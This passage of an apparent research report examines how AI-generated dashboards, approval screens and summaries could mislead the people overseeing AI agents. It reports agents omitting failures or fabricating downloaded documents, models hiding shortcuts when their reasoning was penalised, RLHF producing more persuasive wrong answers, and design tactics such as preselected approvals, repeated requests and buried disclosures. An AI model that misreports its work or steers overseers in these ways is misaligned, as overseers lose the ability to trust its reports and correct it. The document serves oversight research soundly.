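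Prompts with a business goal produced deceptive designs about 16 percentage points more often than prompts with no goal. A company could easily give a similar goal to an agent that builds approval screens, such as "reduce the time agents spend waiting for approval". That would reward quick approvals much as a sales target rewards purchases. The instruction sounds harmless, and if the agent later preselected the approval button, whoever wrote the instruction might never connect the two.

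Telling the models not to deceive helped only a little. A second study tested two of the models on six types of component. When the prompt gave no goal, 54% of components contained a deceptive design. When it included an instruction to avoid deceptive or manipulative patterns, 49% did, and when it listed human values to respect, including privacy and informed consent, 39% did. With only 72 components per prompt, the differences were not statistically significant.

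Chen and colleagues also compared their results with the shopping websites that Mathur and colleagues had searched. Interface interference made up 63% of the deceptive designs in the AI-generated components and about 6% of those on the websites. Chen and colleagues conclude that models rely more on visual steering than human designers do. This comparison is weak, because Mathur and colleagues searched only text and would have missed most visual steering.

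Newer models have replaced all the ones in these two studies, so the percentages don't show what an agent would build today. Mehta and colleagues argue that the causes remain. Models still learn from web pages where manipulative designs are common, and many write code without seeing the page it produces. They trained a small model to find design faults, including dark patterns, in about 10,000 AI-generated pages. But they inserted the faults themselves, so their work doesn't show how often these faults occur when no one inserts them. In *Vibe-Coding or Vibe-Shifting?*, Lin proposes an audit of coding agents and other tools that generate interfaces, which would help fill this gap.

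### Dark patterns in conversation

Overseers also learn about a system from text, such as summaries and answers to questions. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models with 660 prompts designed to elicit six kinds of behaviour: favouring the developer's brand, encouraging the user to keep coming back, flattering the user's opinions, posing as a person, producing harmful content, and changing the meaning of a text when summarising or rephrasing it. Three language models judged the replies, and human experts checked samples.

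On average, 48% of replies showed the behaviour the prompt was meant to elicit. Model averages ranged from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. The prompts were adversarial, so these are not rates for ordinary use. Some categories also stretch the meaning of "dark pattern", since a model that helps with a crime does what its user wants.

The result for changed meaning, the most common behaviour at 79%, is the most relevant to oversight because an agent's summary of its own work could be distorted in the same way. But the prompts were designed to make a model distort a text, so the result is weak evidence of how often a model does so when asked for a plain summary. The judging was also not entirely neutral, since the Gemini judge rated Gemini models as less biased towards their own brand than the other two judges did.

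*DarkBench+* (Liu, Jing and colleagues) extended the test to ten categories and nearly 40 models, with prompts in Chinese and English. The average rate of dark patterns was 28.2% in Chinese and 28.9% in English. In English, rates ranged from about 12% for Claude Opus 4 to 44% for a version of Google's Gemma 3. The most common behaviour was encouraging users to come back, at 75% in English. These results do not show that models improved after the first test, because the prompts and categories had changed.

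The chatbot experiment by Jiang and colleagues includes more recent models and shows large differences between them. When the instruction stated a sales goal openly, the three Gemini models promoted the chosen option in 87 to 91% of replies and GPT-5.4-mini did so in 31%. GPT-6.1-sol did so in at most 2.1% of replies in any version of the test. Twelve of the 15 models used customers' stated distress or money worries to support the sale. These differences suggest that a company can't assume its next model will treat such instructions as the last one did. The experiment does not measure unprompted manipulation, because the models were following an instruction.

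Shi and colleagues studied whether people notice manipulation in conversation. They interviewed 34 people aged 18 to 29 and showed each of them 11 pairs of chatbot replies, with one reply in each pair containing a dark pattern and the other neutral. Participants readily noticed intrusive questions, commercial bias and false claims of authority. They often missed flattery and excessive length, which they took for normal chatbot behaviour, especially when they were concentrating on a task or doubted their own judgement. Some recognised a dark pattern but still preferred the reply containing it because it was comforting or convenient.

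Real overseers are likely to miss more than these participants did, because they would see one summary with no neutral version to compare it with, and nobody would ask them whether it was manipulative.

### Dark patterns on an approval screen

Four dark patterns could easily appear on an interface for overseeing AI agents. This is an inference from research that observed something similar to each of them in AI-generated shop pages or text.

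| Possible pattern in oversight | Closest observation in AI-generated material | Evidence from oversight interfaces |
|---|---|---|
| "Approve" is already selected | Newsletter boxes ticked in advance, in pages studied by Krauß and colleagues | None, inferred |
| Stopping an agent takes more steps than letting it continue | Membership forms with no option to cancel, in components studied by Chen and colleagues | None, inferred |
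| The same request returns after a refusal | Three cases of nagging in the final pages studied by Krauß and colleagues | None, inferred |
| A reassuring summary hides an important detail | Missing information in shop components, and changed meaning in texts tested by Kran and colleagues | Indirect, from people who missed errors in agents' work |

The evidence in the last row comes from studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, in which people accepted wrong answers because the outline of the agent's steps looked reasonable. Nobody designed those displays to mislead, and the researchers did not call them dark patterns.

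The simplest case is a preselected "Approve", which lets the engineer approve a request by pressing Enter but requires moving the selection to reject it. Claude Code users already approve nearly all permission prompts, so its effect would be hard to detect from approval rates alone. The company could leave both options unselected, which would add one action per request.

Extra steps before stopping an agent are sometimes justified. If the agent is halfway through moving a database, an abrupt stop could leave the data split between the old and new locations, so a confirmation message is reasonable. It is less reasonable if the agent can start the same move without confirmation. A designer can check for this imbalance by counting the steps needed to start an action, let it continue and stop it, and asking whether the risks justify the differences.

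Repeated requests work because the agent can ask again after each refusal and needs only one approval. Suppose the engineer has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous request each time it appears, independently of earlier decisions. If the agent asks five times, the chance of at least one approval is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. An agent may have good reason to ask again when it has new information, so the interface could show the earlier refusal and what has changed since, and block repeat requests when nothing has changed.

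Hiding details is the hardest to judge because every summary does it. In progressive disclosure, designers show the main points first and put the rest behind a click, which usually helps the reader. Chen and colleagues note that shops also use it to bury information about privacy. In the sales report example, an AI could sensibly put the list of edited files behind a click. It would be a dark pattern to also hide there that all staff can now read customer records, because the engineer would probably decide differently after seeing that.

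### What consumer law forbids

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act is the EU's most direct rule on dark patterns. It forbids online platforms from designing or running interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The act's preamble covers designs that do this on purpose or in effect, so a platform can't defend itself by saying nobody intended the result.

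The article also names three practices on which the European Commission may issue guidance: giving one choice more prominence than another, asking again after the user has already chosen, and making a service harder to leave than to join. These closely match the preselected button, the repeated request and the slow stop control.

However, Article 25 would rarely apply to an oversight interface. It covers online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, which store users' information and spread it to the public. A company's internal dashboard does not spread information to the public. The act protects business users of platforms as well as private ones, so it would not exclude overseers for using an interface professionally. The EU's older directive on unfair commercial practices would exclude them, because it protects only consumers, meaning people who act outside their trade or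 profession.

California's privacy law bars companies from using dark patterns to obtain consent, and the Federal Trade Commission has published a report on companies that use them to manipulate consumers. Both focus on what businesses do to their customers, so neither offers an obvious remedy for an engineer whose employer installed a misleading approval screen.

The EU's AI Act comes closer, even without its rules on human oversight. As Kran and colleagues note, it prohibits AI systems that use manipulative techniques to impair people's decisions. This prohibition isn't limited to consumers and includes harm to third parties, so it could in principle cover a system that manipulated an overseer into exposing customers' records. But the harm has to be significant, and the Act bans manipulative and deceptive techniques only when they are used "purposefully". An "Approve" button that an AI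 agent preselected out of habit would probably fall outside the ban.

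## Optimising images, layouts and choices against human perception

An agent that preselects "Approve" may be copying other web pages. Software can also search for designs that change what people notice or choose, and it may find some that no human designer has thought of. The search needs a model that predicts how people will respond, an objective that scores the predicted responses, a way to try many alternatives, and a limit on what it can change.

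| Part | In an image experiment | On a dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Model of human response | A neural network that labels photos | A model that predicts which rows an overseer will open and which requests they will reject |
| Objective | People report a cat when shown a dog | Overseers find more faults, or agents wait less |
| Search | Adjusting pixels | Trying different orders, colours, wordings and delivery times |
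| Limit | Total change to the pixels | Every statement has to be true |

The software searches the permitted versions of a display for the one whose predicted viewer response scores highest on a chosen objective. The calm and urgent dashboards described earlier differed in seven design choices, each with two settings, which can be combined into 2⁷ = 128 dashboards, all accurate. A person might compare three or four of these, but software could score all 128 in seconds. It would recommend very different dashboards depending on whether the objective rewarded finding policy breaches or finishing reviews quickly.

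Researchers have mostly tested this method on photographs, games and simple decisions, so applying the results to dashboards takes some inference.

### Changing what people see

Tiny changes to a photo's pixels can make an image-recognition network mislabel it. To find such a change, software calculates how making each pixel slightly brighter or darker would affect the network's answer. It then adjusts the pixels in the direction that makes a mistake more likely, keeps the total change within a set limit, and repeats. Nobody can run this calculation on a human brain, so researchers run it on networks and test whether the resulting pictures also affect people.

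Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, searched for image changes that fooled ten vision networks at once. They showed the altered pictures to 38 people for about a fifteenth of a second, followed by flashes of noise, and asked them to choose between two labels, such as cat and dog. People made more mistakes with these changes than with the same changes turned upside down, so poorer picture quality alone doesn't explain the effect. When neither label was right, people still tended to choose the one the researchers had targeted. With unlimited time, people generally named the pictures correctly.

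*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports three experiments without a time limit, each with about 390 people. Participants saw two slightly different versions of one photo and had to say, for example, which of two omelettes looked more like a cat. They favoured the version altered towards "cat", and did so more often when the changes were larger. But they made relatively few mistakes when asked to name a single picture, even with the largest changes, so the changes mattered mainly when people had almost no other basis for their answer.

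Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found much larger effects using "robustified" networks, which are trained on altered images so that small changes fool them less easily. In their study, 119 people looked at pictures and chose among nine kinds of animal. Changes of the same size had little effect when they came from an ordinary network.

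| Experiment | Viewing time | Size of change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | 63–71 milliseconds | 32 of 255 brightness levels | Error rate 4 to 9 percentage points higher than with upside-down changes |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, smallest change | Unlimited | 2 of 255 brightness levels | 52% chose the intended picture (50% by chance) |
| Gaziv and colleagues | 200 milliseconds | 30 units, when two photos typically differ by about 130 | 60% reported the intended animal (11% by chance) |

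The first row's effect size comes from Veerabadran and colleagues, whose first experiment matches the one by Elsayed and colleagues. For comparison with the second row, a neural network not used in the search chose the intended picture 85.3% of the time. When Gaziv and colleagues aimed only to stop people recognising the original animal, they succeeded about 90% of the time, and viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

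However, the pictures made with robustified networks contain recognisable features of the new animal, so people who reported it were partly describing what was there. The equivalent on a dashboard would be to change what the text says. Changing very few pixels can turn an 8 into a 3 and make the number false, so a limit on pixel changes offers an overseer little protection.

Researchers also disagree about how similarly people and neural networks see images. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can often predict how a machine will label a picture made to fool it. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* replies that the agreement is weak, varies widely between people and pictures, and falls almost to chance under tighter controls. It suggests that people were making educated guesses from features such as colour. That explanation is less convincing when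 people report the intended animal more than five times as often as chance.

### Moving people's gaze

Overseers mostly read words and numbers, so redirecting their attention is a more realistic concern than altering what they see. Saliency models predict which parts of an image will draw people's eyes. *Saliency Driven Image Manipulation* (2016) describes software that can make a region more or less salient. In one photo, the software highlighted a bird and obscured a leaf. Given a different target, it could presumably have done the opposite.

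Eye tracking shows that such edits change where people look. In an example from *Guiding human gaze with convolutional neural networks* (2017), nobody looked first at a bicycle in the original photo, but several people did after the edit. *Deep Saliency Prior for Reducing Visual Distraction* (2021) used recolouring, camouflage and other edits, and found that people's gaze shifted as intended. *GazeFusion* (2024) generated new pictures to match a chosen map of attention. In an eye-tracking study with 50 of its pictures, it directed people's gaze better than two other methods.

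*Look here! A parametric learning based approach to redirect visual attention* (2020) reports a method for editing images that shifts people's attention, keeps the images realistic, and runs fast enough to adjust high-resolution video interactively. The paper lists website design among the possible uses.

These methods suit a dashboard better than the animal pictures, because a system can move attention from one row to another without stating anything false. They may also be hard to prevent with design rules. *Adversarial Attacks on Human Vision* (2022) explains that different images can have the same saliency map, and so draw the eye to the same place. If a company banned grey text for serious alerts, there would still be many other ways to make an alert easy to overlook.

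Salience mainly describes the first, involuntary stage of attention. People in the *GazeFusion* study were browsing pictures, whereas an engineer who wants to know about access changes can search for the word "access" and find the relevant row whatever its colour. Edits that steer gaze would probably matter most when overseers skim a screen without knowing what they are looking for, which is common when they check for unexpected behaviour.

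### Steering a series of choices

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) applied the method to repeated decisions. The researchers first trained a neural network to predict people's choices from records of ordinary play. They then trained a second system against this network, because training it directly on people would have taken far too long. The second system learned by trial and error which rewards or events would produce the target behaviour, and the researchers then tested it on new people.

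| Task | People in training data | People tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one of two squares | 484 | 157 | Chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with an even split of 50% |
| Press a key for common shapes but not for rare ones | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random |
| Invest money with a partner over ten rounds | 232 | 209 with a selfish partner, 155 with a fair one | The selfish system earned more, and the fair one produced more equal earnings |

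In the first task, the system had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square. It tended to put rewards on the target square when people were likely to choose that square, and on the other square when people were unlikely to choose the other one. People therefore experienced the target as more rewarding, even though the totals were equal. An audit of an oversight interface could miss a similar imbalance if it only counted favourable and unfavourable reports and ignored when people were likely to read them.

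The second task is the closest to answering approval requests, since people had to respond to routine items and hold back on rare ones. Each person saw 350 shapes, a tenth of them rare. The system had no information about how that person was doing and could change only the order of the shapes. It placed more of the rare ones near the end, when people made more mistakes, and errors rose by a modest 23%. The task tests quick reactions to a simple rule, while an engineer may approve a bad command because they don't understand it. A company could use a similar model to schedule important reviews for when its overseers make the fewest mistakes.

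In the investment game, people decided how much to send to the system. The experimenters tripled that amount, and the system decided how much to return. The selfish version returned a lot at first and much less later. Similarly, a few weeks of helpful summaries would be weak evidence about later ones if the system that writes them can change its approach.

These systems depend heavily on how well they model people. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained a system against a simple learning algorithm instead of human data, and it got the target choice only 58.1% of the time when tested against their model of people. Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025), in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, held a competition to bias people's choices between two options of equal value. The experiment had more than 3,000 participants, according to Neuroscience News' *Modeling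 Human Behavior with Math*. The best schedule of rewards came from a computer model that combines several known habits of choice, and it beat schedules based on psychological intuition. A designer with a good enough model of overseers may therefore not need to know why a layout works.

### Explanations fitted to their readers

The experiment whose setup most resembles an oversight interface concerns explanations of AI advice. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin asked people to make decisions such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year or whether a text was toxic. An AI system recommended an answer and showed how much each feature, such as age or occupation, had contributed to that recommendation.

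Li and Yin recorded how 272 people across four tasks used AI advice. They trained models that predicted people's decisions with 65 to 79% accuracy, then searched for explanations that would lead people to the decisions the researchers had chosen. They kept the recommendation the same and favoured explanations that, on balance, still supported it.

Li and Yin tried two objectives. The first was to bias people against a particular group, such as women in the income task. People's decisions became significantly less fair on at least one measure in three of the four tasks. The second was to lead people to the answer most likely to be right, which Li and Yin estimated by combining human and AI judgements. Accuracy rose in three of the four tasks. The exception was spotting toxic text, where people were already right more than 80% of the time.

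People rated both kinds of fitted explanation about as transparent and useful as standard ones. Li and Yin conclude that people generally don't notice anything wrong. The ratings support this only indirectly, because the survey asked about qualities such as usefulness and trust, not about whether anyone had altered the explanation.

A more serious limit for oversight is that the fitted explanations were made up. The search started from random numbers and had no access to the AI system's workings, so even the helpful explanations didn't describe how the system had reached its recommendation. An overseer who relied on them might make better decisions about each case but learn nothing reliable about the system. A search restricted to true statements would have fewer options, and these results don't show how much it could still influence decisions.

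### Learning when to interrupt, and whom

Software can adapt the timing of a message to people as well as its content. Li and Yin cite earlier research that used models of human behaviour to decide when to show programmers code suggestions. A system that sends alerts could similarly learn when to send them by varying the delivery time and keeping the times that work best. Those times depend on how success is measured. If the measure is a fast click, the system may learn to send alerts when the engineer is in a hurry, but it may learn to wait for a quieter hour if the measure is whether the engineer opened the raw record.

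A system could also tailor its displays to one person. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 116,715 answers about ambiguous handwritten digits from 246 people, or about 475 each. Training networks on the whole group's answers improved predictions of what people would see by about 20 percentage points. Further training on one person's answers added about 5 points and helped for 241 of the 246 people. The researchers then made digits that two particular people were likely to read differently, and report that these worked significantly better than a random baseline. *NeuroVolve* (2025) uses models of individuals' brain activity to generate personalised images, although a change in brain activity may not change a decision.

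Most of the improvement in Wei and colleagues' predictions came from data about people in general, so a system could fit a display fairly well to an overseer it had never dealt with. It could also collect individual data quickly, since an engineer who answers 50 approval requests a day gives 475 answers in about two weeks. But at the approval rates Anthropic has reported for Claude Code, first 93% and later 97%, only about 14 to 33 of those answers would be rejections, so the system would learn little from them. It would probably learn more from records of how long the engineer reads and which logs they open.

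Some people are also harder to steer. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues studied choices in two of the tasks that Dezfouli and colleagues used. People's behaviour beforehand predicted how susceptible they would be (a correlation of −0.60), and 36% were resistant. George and colleagues propose fitting a small model to each user's behaviour and flagging changes outside the natural range. A company could do this with its overseers' decisions, but those decisions also change when the work changes, so a flag would be a reason to inspect the interface rather than proof that it was steering anyone.

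### From the laboratory to an overseer's screen

Most participants in these experiments were volunteers or online workers doing short tasks with little at stake. Overseers may have years of experience and understand the harm an open customer database could cause. They can often stop and check the raw record, which should weaken effects that depend on a quick glance. Participants also decided alone, while an overseer can ask a colleague. The colleague will help less if both look at the same screen, since a layout that influences people in general will probably influence them both.

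A dashboard's content also changes every day, so it needs rules for ordering and wording events that haven't happened yet, whereas an edit to a photo has to work only on that photo. Models of people can fail in unfamiliar situations too. Dezfouli and colleagues' system produced the target choice 76.4% of the time in simulation but 70% with real people, perhaps partly because the test participants differed from those in the training data.

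Other features of real work would make steering easier. Laboratory sessions are short, while a company may show an interface to thousands of people for years. Suppose a new layout raises the share of decisions that go one way from 50% to 52%. The standard error of the measured share after n decisions is about √(0.25/n), so the shift reaches two standard errors after 2,500 decisions. One overseer making 50 such decisions a day would take ten working weeks to make that many. If 10,000 overseers used the product at the same rate, they would take a few minutes, and the developer could then test another small change.

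A click shows immediately whether a design led to an approval, but a mistaken approval may go undiscovered for months, or forever. A system that learns from clicks will therefore get much more feedback on whether it wins approval than on whether it helps people find faults, unless the company plants known faults and records whether people catch them.

On this evidence, a system with enough data could plausibly influence which rows overseers read first and how they decide close cases. There is little reason to think it could make an attentive engineer misread the plain sentence "Agent opened customer records to all staff", and the greater danger is that the engineer never reads it.

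### Making real faults easier to see

The same methods can help people see images more accurately. *L-WISE* (Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, 2024) used a robustified network to make photos of animals look more like the animals they showed. People who saw each photo for 17 milliseconds correctly named 84% of those with the strongest enhancement, compared with 75% of the originals. Standard tools for adjusting light and contrast made no significant difference.

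Talbot and colleagues then taught novices to tell apart four kinds of moth, four kinds of skin lesion, or harmless and precancerous colon tissue. One group began with easy, enhanced images and moved gradually to harder, unaltered ones, while a control group trained on randomly chosen ordinary images. Both groups then took a test with ordinary images. The first group did better in all three tasks and finished training 20 to 23% faster.

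| Training | Moths identified correctly | Skin lesions identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 47% | 38% |
| Easier images, unaltered and in mixed order | 58% | 45% |
| Easier and enhanced images, moving to harder ones | 60% | 47% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% |

The differences between the second and third rows weren't statistically significant, so choosing clear examples may provide most of the benefit. A company could train overseers on clear, unaltered records from past incidents, then test them on ordinary logs. This would also avoid a problem Talbot and colleagues describe, in which strong enhancement made harmless moles all look like smooth, uniform blobs. Overseers who had seen only records made uniform in this way might not recognise the variety of harmless access changes in real logs.

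Enhancement is riskier on a live dashboard because it depends on knowing the right answer. Talbot and colleagues had a correct label for every image, but a monitor has only its own estimate of whether an action is harmful. If the monitor classed the 2:14 a.m. access change as routine, enhancing the display to match would make the change look even more routine.

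## Why an AI system's displays might favour the system

In the sales report example, the agent left a customer database open to all staff, and its summary read "Permissions updated to complete task". The summary is true, and it makes the agent look good. It could have come to be worded this way for three reasons.

The wording may be a habit the model learned from logs of software changes, which are full of such phrases. It may also come from training, if training rewarded the summaries people accepted and people accepted bland ones more often. Or it may be deliberate concealment, if the agent avoided a plainer sentence because it worked out that the engineer would object. The summary looks the same in every case, so the company would have to vary the conditions to find out which explanation is right.

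| Route | What to vary | Result that would point to this route |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited habit | Whose work the model summarises | The wording is as bland for a stranger's work as for the model's own |
| Selection by approval | How much training on approvals the model has had | Summaries get blander with more of this training |
| Deliberate concealment | Whether the model expects anyone to read the raw record | The access change appears in the summary only when the model expects a check |

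The routes can overlap. Selection acts on inherited habits, because training on approvals strengthens wordings that the model already produces occasionally. A model could also learn from approvals to be candid only when a check seems likely, without reasoning about the overseer. A positive result in the last row would therefore be strong evidence of a problem, but weaker evidence that the model was acting on a plan.

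The remedy depends on why the display favours the system. If the cause is a habit, a better template may correct it. If training selected for such displays, the company needs to change what training rewards. If the system conceals things deliberately, the company can't rely on the system's own account at all.

### Habits that happen to flatter

A system's displays might favour the system because of design habits it inherited from training, and this explanation needs the fewest assumptions. The models that Chen and colleagues tested put deceptive designs into about half of their shop components, although they were not instructed to sell and had nothing to gain from a shopper's decision.

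Alessa and colleagues' study of news summaries suggests how a general habit of understatement could look like self-interest. The models made negative interviews sound milder more often than they made neutral ones sound harsher, although the interviews had nothing to do with the models. An agent that describes everything a little too mildly will also understate its own mistakes, and an overseer who reads only the agent's reports on itself could easily mistake this for self-protection.

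### The approval loop

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe how selection by approval could reinforce itself. Overseers who face too many requests get tired and begin to accept explanations because the wording is fluent. The developer counts these approvals as success and uses them in training. The system then produces more confident summaries and more simplified plans that are easy to skim, which makes careful review even less likely. The loop can start without anyone intending it, whenever the developer measures approval and approval is not a reliable sign of the correct, well-examined work the developer wants.

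Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential" and argue for it without testing it. Some parts of it have better evidence than others. The best-supported part is that review gets worse as requests pile up, as it did in Anthropic's trial with planted commands.

Some evidence also suggests that fluent text wins approval. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took ChatGPT's fluent style as a sign of accuracy, and other research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. However, these findings concern people in general. Tiredness would drive the loop only if tired people favoured fluent summaries over plain ones more than rested people do.

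It is less clear how often approvals of agents' work feed back into training. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, and Mitchell and colleagues report that companies often evaluate deployed agents by task completion, user disapproval and similar signals. Such evaluation doesn't itself train the model, but a company that keeps whichever version of a product draws fewer complaints is also selecting for approval, only more slowly. Mitchell and colleagues note that developers increasingly use feedback from AI models instead of people. This would weaken the loop they describe, unless the AI judges also overrate fluent text.

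How strongly approvals can shape a system depends on how much they differ between one kind of summary and another. Suppose that 10% of a model's summaries are bland and the rest are plain, and that each round of training changes the share of each style in proportion to its approval rate. If s is the bland share, and b and p are the approval rates for bland and plain summaries, the share after one more round is

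s′ = sb / (sb + (1 − s)p)

If overseers approve 90% of bland summaries and 60% of plain ones, bland summaries make up 46% of all summaries after five rounds and 86% after ten. If they approve 99% of bland summaries and 95% of plain ones, the bland share takes 54 rounds to exceed half. If they approve everything, the share never changes.

Real training methods are more complicated, and some magnify small differences between scores, so the number of rounds means little. But the formula does suggest that selection in the loop is strongest when people still reject a good deal of work and do so for the wrong reasons. Overseers who approve everything are useless as a safeguard, but their approvals also teach the system nothing. Claude Code's permission prompts, which users nearly always approve, therefore leave much less room for this selection than its plans, which users often reject.

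Mitchell and colleagues propose looking for the loop in real use by tracking whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user shows signs of fatigue. This pattern could also have a harmless cause, such as a tired user asking for shorter answers.

### More convincing without being more correct

The best-known experiment on the last part of the loop is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, a developer trains a model to get high ratings from people or, more often, from software that predicts people's ratings.

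In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests. The evaluators judged answers from each model before and after training without knowing which version they were seeing.

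The researchers used three rewards, two for reading and one for programming. One reading reward was based on people's ratings of similar answers, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models' replies. A program earned the programming reward if it passed the two simplest available tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

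| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models barely improved at either task. Their arguments for wrong answers became more consistent, and their invented evidence became more believable. Their faulty programs became harder to read but passed the tests that evaluators wrote. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models improved and misled people far less often, which suggests that the original reward caused the misleading behaviour.

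Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model, so tiredness doesn't seem to explain these results. If the findings hold, approval can select for misleading answers even when evaluators make an effort.

The findings of *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* are in serious doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected the problems in one of the three experiments, ran it again and found no evidence for the original claims. They didn't repeat the other two, so those results are questionable but not refuted. They don't dispute that training on approval creates an incentive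 to mislead.

The figures in the table therefore probably describe training with a badly flawed reward, and shouldn't be used to estimate the effects of ordinary training. But flawed rewards also occur at large developers, and Google has published measurements from one such accident.

### Google's accidental penalty

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers search this text for signs of trouble. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) gives Google's account of a training run that penalised shortcuts, which are ways to get a good score without doing the task properly. The penalty was accidentally applied to the written reasoning too.

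According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared in the model's reasoning, fell by 61% over the run, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. Cheng (2026) quotes the main passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

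If the signs in the solutions fairly reflect the number of shortcuts, there were 1,260 shortcuts at the end for every 1,000 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts rose from 112 to about 459, while mentioned ones fell only from 888 to about 801. A dashboard that counted shortcut-related terms would have shown a fall of three fifths, although by this estimate the number of shortcuts rose by about a quarter.

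In a comparable run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall. But the affected run was small and was not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

A model can avoid a penalty of this kind by taking fewer shortcuts or by mentioning them less, and the training rewards both. The same holds for anything a model writes about its own conduct. Suppose the engineer's company gives agents lower marks for jobs whose summaries admit to changing access settings. Agents could learn either to leave the settings alone or to write something vaguer, such as "Permissions updated to complete task". If the marks depend only on the summary, the training does not favour leaving the settings alone.

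Reports are probably more exposed to this pressure than reasoning is. A developer can leave the reasoning out of the grading, and Google cited the incident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning. Leaving out the final report is much harder, because that is what users read and rate.

### What happens when a rule demands full disclosure

The company could instead compare each summary with the raw record and penalise omissions. This would remove the reward for leaving things out, but it could encourage agents to report far too much.

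Something similar happens in government, the legal scholar Wendy Wagner argues in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010). She says US law fails to make participants in regulation filter what they send to agencies, so they err on the side of sending too much. Regulated firms can thus overload the officials who are supposed to control them. In a 2011 version, Wagner adds that some of the legal doctrines responsible were meant to make government decisions more open, but they "inadvertently" reward participants for overwhelming agencies with complex information. The decisions end up obscure to nearly everyone except well-informed insiders.

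Wagner's explanation rests on incentives, so it doesn't require firms to plot against regulators. A firm that submits every study it has may simply be protecting itself against a later complaint that it left something out. An agent penalised for omissions could likewise learn to write forty accurate pages that disclose the open database on page 31, where the engineer would probably miss it.

The comparison shows how a disclosure rule can create overload, but it isn't evidence that AI systems already behave this way. Developers can also respond faster than legislators, changing a reward within days if reports become too long. They could limit a report's length and require the most serious events to come first. But someone would then have to decide what counts as serious, and if the agent decides, its judgement again determines what the engineer sees.

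### Agents that leave out their failures

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, tested whether agents admit that they couldn't do a job. The title refers to research on organisations, where subordinates sometimes hide bad news from their superiors. The paper defines "agentic upward deception" as any case where

Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g)

Here g is the user's goal, τ is the full record of what the agent did, and R is its final report. The function Φ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the condition holds when the report indicates success but the record indicates failure.

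The researchers gave 11 models 200 tasks with ordinary requests in fields such as medicine, law and economics, and added an obstacle to each. In some tasks, they disabled every tool that could open the file the agent needed. GPT-4.1 did best, but it still failed to report the problem 27.5% of the time, compared with 97.5% for Kimi-k2. Failure to report was even more common when the file opened normally but didn't contain the answer.

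In another set of tasks, the agent couldn't read the right file but could read one beside it with a similar name. GLM-4.5 used the wrong file without saying so in 90% of cases, while Llama 3.1 405B seldom did. The remaining tasks asked agents to download a document when they had no download tool, and in some of these the document didn't exist. Most agents usually hid the failure. In a significant share of cases, they made up the document, saved it under the requested name and carried on as if they had downloaded it.

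A language model, GPT-5, judged the reports. It counted an agent as honest if the agent disclosed or even hinted at a guess or substitution, so a strict standard doesn't explain the high rates. Instructions meant to prevent the behaviour reduced it only a little.

Guo and colleagues use the word "deception", but they say explicitly that their definition does not treat the behaviour as a malicious policy, and the study doesn't establish deliberate concealment. Some of the behaviour probably comes from the fixed answer formats that some tasks required. The researchers found that strict formats made unreported failures much more common. An agent that may reply only with A, B, C or D, for example, can't report that the file wouldn't open.

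The definition also counts mismatches in only one direction. It excludes an agent that finished a job but wrongly reported failure, so the rates can't show whether agents' errors favour the agents more often than not. The rates also can't show whether agents would be more candid if they expected somebody to read the log, because the user in these tasks sees only the final report.

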